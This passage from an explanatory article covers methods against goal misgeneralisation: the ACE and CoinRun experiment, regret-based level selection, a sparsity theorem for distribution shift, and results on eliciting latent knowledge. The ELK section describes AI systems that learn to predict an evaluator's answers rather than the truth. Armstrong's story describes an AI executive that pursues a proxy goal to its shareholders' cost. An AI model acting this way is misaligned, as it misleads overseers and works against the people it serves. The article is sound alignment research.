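2. Explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. Compare these images with the earlier records and produce two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.
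4. Show a person two images, one that scores highly under each candidate. The person picks the image that shows success, which provides one bit of information.
5. Train for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as the reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. This is possible in CoinRun because an agent can meet both goals by picking up the coin and then going right.

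Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they included a simple program that always moves right and sometimes jumps.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.5% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

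The simple program got the coin in more than half the levels because the coin often lay in its path. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right wall with the coin behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues correctly report that the ACE agent's gain over the simple program was more than four times the standard agent's, but the standard agent's gain was tiny. ACE with the human choice still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, 12.6 percentage points fewer than the standard agent.

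### How far the result supports a solution

The paper, subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, expresses the hope that ACE could be developed into a full solution. The experiment does show that old rewards, new images and one human choice can produce a usable "get the coin" goal. This is an achievement because the rewards alone fitted "go right" equally well.

The third step, in which ACE produces the candidates, is the hardest to assess because the paper calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how the step works. In an earlier demonstration, Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, also did not explain how its algorithm produced candidates. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. The classifier learned to tell the photographs apart by brightness, and the company's algorithm then found a second rule that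 identified the tanks. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper.

The experiment also lacks two useful comparisons. The first is an agent given the same extra training steps as the ACE agent, but with "go right" as its reward. The ACE agent trained further in the kind of level used for the test, and the standard agent did not, although this extra training was only 0.05% of the 200 million steps that the standard agent received. The second is an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, which would show how many coins a good player can reach. Without that figure, it is unclear how many of ACE's misses come from a wrong goal and how many from monsters.

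The coin was also a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. This is covariate shift, because "coin" is still the correct description wherever the coin is. The experiment did not test whether ACE can determine if a goal extends to a new class, such as a gem or a banknote. The yellow gem test in the previous section is closer to that problem.

Finally, ACE had to choose between only two candidates. Armstrong told AXRP that the number two reflects a human judgement about which features matter. A more realistic task could have many plausible goals, and one bit can distinguish between only two.

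### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a different approach, which makes the wrong goal costly during training. An adversary, a second part of the training system, picks levels in which the agent has high regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − the agent's reward

Suppose an agent always runs to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually lies. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, the agent's regret is 0 when the cheese is in that corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore chooses more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent earns little reward until it learns to seek the cheese.

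Regret is a better guide for the adversary than low reward. In a maze where walls surround the cheese, every agent earns nothing, and regret is 0 because no agent could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an adversary that selects levels only for low reward can fail to correct the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any agent.

Ideally, this training produces a minimax-regret agent, whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this ideal also earns within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of the available levels. This holds even if the levels that distinguish the two goals are very rare in ordinary training and very common in use. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. Designers must also be able to train the agent in the rare levels and reward it correctly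 there.

The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that had learned to collect keys would therefore waste time on keys it did not need.

In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

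Regret-based training usually needed fewer levels that distinguished the goals. In the corner task, every version learned the right goal when 1% of levels did so. The most advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to high-regret levels. With exact regret values, it was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available for real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level as an estimate of the best possible reward. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the chest task. Agents rarely earn a high reward by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret can be much too low.

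ACE needs images from the new setting and a person who can choose between candidate goals. Regret-based training instead needs correct rewards in strange levels, but nobody has to identify the wrong goal in advance. Its adversary can only search levels that the simulator can build, so if the simulator has no gems, the agent gets no training on how to treat them.

### When the data justify an extension

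Both methods add information that the original training lacked. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) ask when a rule learned from the original data alone should work on a different distribution. They answer this for sparse rules, which depend on only a few of the available features.

Suppose there are n features, and both the true rule f and the learned rule h use at most k of them. Let d, the VC dimension, measure how flexible the rules on any k features can be. The theorem requires a number of training examples m of at least:

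m = C · ((d + k · log n) / ε) · log(1 / (δ · ε))

Here C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on the new distribution, provided an overlap condition holds. This condition requires the features used by f or h to have the same joint distribution in training and the new setting. All other features can change in any way.

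The proof uses the fact that whether f and h agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the distribution of those features stays the same, so does the rate of disagreement. A standard result for ordinary test data limits that rate.

The condition has to include the features of h as well as those of f. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs. A rule that uses only the animal fits the training data perfectly, and so does a rule that uses the animal but swaps its answers if the pixel is yellow. If the pixel is yellow in new photographs, the theorem still covers the first rule but not the second, which gets every one of them wrong.

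Exact equality is a strong requirement, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker one. Any combination of the relevant features with probability at least ε in the new setting must have at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/r.

The theorem covers classifiers rather than agents, but CoinRun's two goals, touching the coin and reaching the right end, can be treated as rules for recognizing success. Each rule needs one feature, so sparsity does not favour either. In the original training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so r is zero and the guarantee does not apply. If the coin is placed as in the test levels in 2% of training levels, r is at least 0.02 and the guarantee applies, but it requires roughly 50 times as many examples.

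The same reasoning applies to the network that placed dogs among cats. If it recognizes cats by their fur, but the true rule also depends on snout shape, the condition covers both features. The training images never combined fur with a dog's snout, so the theorem guarantees nothing about dogs.

Sparsity also depends on which features one starts with. In 1946, the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which Aaronson and colleagues define as green until January 1, 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald seen so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. "Green" is sparser if one starts with green and blue, because it ignores the date, but Goodman argued that people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic concept would find "green" more complicated.

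Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account assumes the world is already divided into features. A second version of their theorem replaces individual features with a few directions in feature space. This version does not depend on how the axes are rotated, but it still starts from a given description of the input.

They illustrate the role of sparsity with US census data. They trained a model on data from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. When the model used about 100 of the 711 available columns, its accuracy, averaged over the two income groups, was 87.5% on Californians outside the training data and 86.8% on Texans. When it used about 700 columns, its accuracy was 87.6% on Californians and 77.3% on Texans.

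The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, which fits the theory. The test does not check the overlap condition itself, because it compares columns one at a time and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

### Correct labels and an undetermined aim

Better labels cannot always solve the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the AI could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would answer. The two predictions match in training but differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

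The paper proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same optimal behaviour throughout training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training method doesn't favour some of the agents that behave optimally in training over others, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. CoinRun with a fixed coin is an example. The result shows only that this can happen, and doesn't establish whether it will or how often.

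A second theorem is stronger but applies to fewer cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally predicts the evaluator's answers instead of reporting its own best guess.

The general result does not rule out learning the intended rule, because real training methods favour some rules over others. A bias towards sparse rules is one example, though it helps only if the intended rule is the sparser one. Adding information from outside the original training data can also help, as ACE does with the human choice and regret-based training does with rewards in rare levels.

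ACE and DivDis choose between candidates by asking a person about cases where the candidates differ. This would fail in the code example, where the candidates differ on the cases the engineer gets wrong. The engineer's answers would match the candidate that predicts the engineer, so the procedure would select the wrong one. CoinRun avoids this problem because anyone can see whether the agent has reached the coin.

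### When people do not know the answer

Sometimes there is no correct answer yet for a person to give. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained to raise its company's share price. The AI starts producing semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and shareholders receive the prototypes. The public objects, the government bans further production, and the company closes.

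As the AI had planned, the shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them great prestige, listen well and manage their online accounts.

Two concepts splinter in this story. The first is value to shareholders, which no longer matches the share price. People could assess that value by comparing the benefits of the teddies with the money lost. The second is the morality of making such creatures. Few people have settled views on this, and Armstrong says he could decide either way after learning more about the creatures' preferences and capacity to suffer.

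People would probably reason from familiar cases, such as pets, servants or the use of human tissue. Armstrong points out that their conclusion might depend on which comparison came to mind first, or on how they heard about the teddies. He still thinks human judgement has limits worth copying. For example, people rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the right way to raise a share price.

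He told AXRP that no theory guarantees that values can be extended well to every new situation, and none shows that the attempt must fail. He gave the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as an example of success, since it went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended.

An AI that asked one person to choose between two candidate values could therefore get the opposite answer if it introduced the question differently. Averaging the candidates would not necessarily help either, because the two may conflict. An agent in CoinRun can collect the coin and still go right, but a company has to choose whether to make the teddies.
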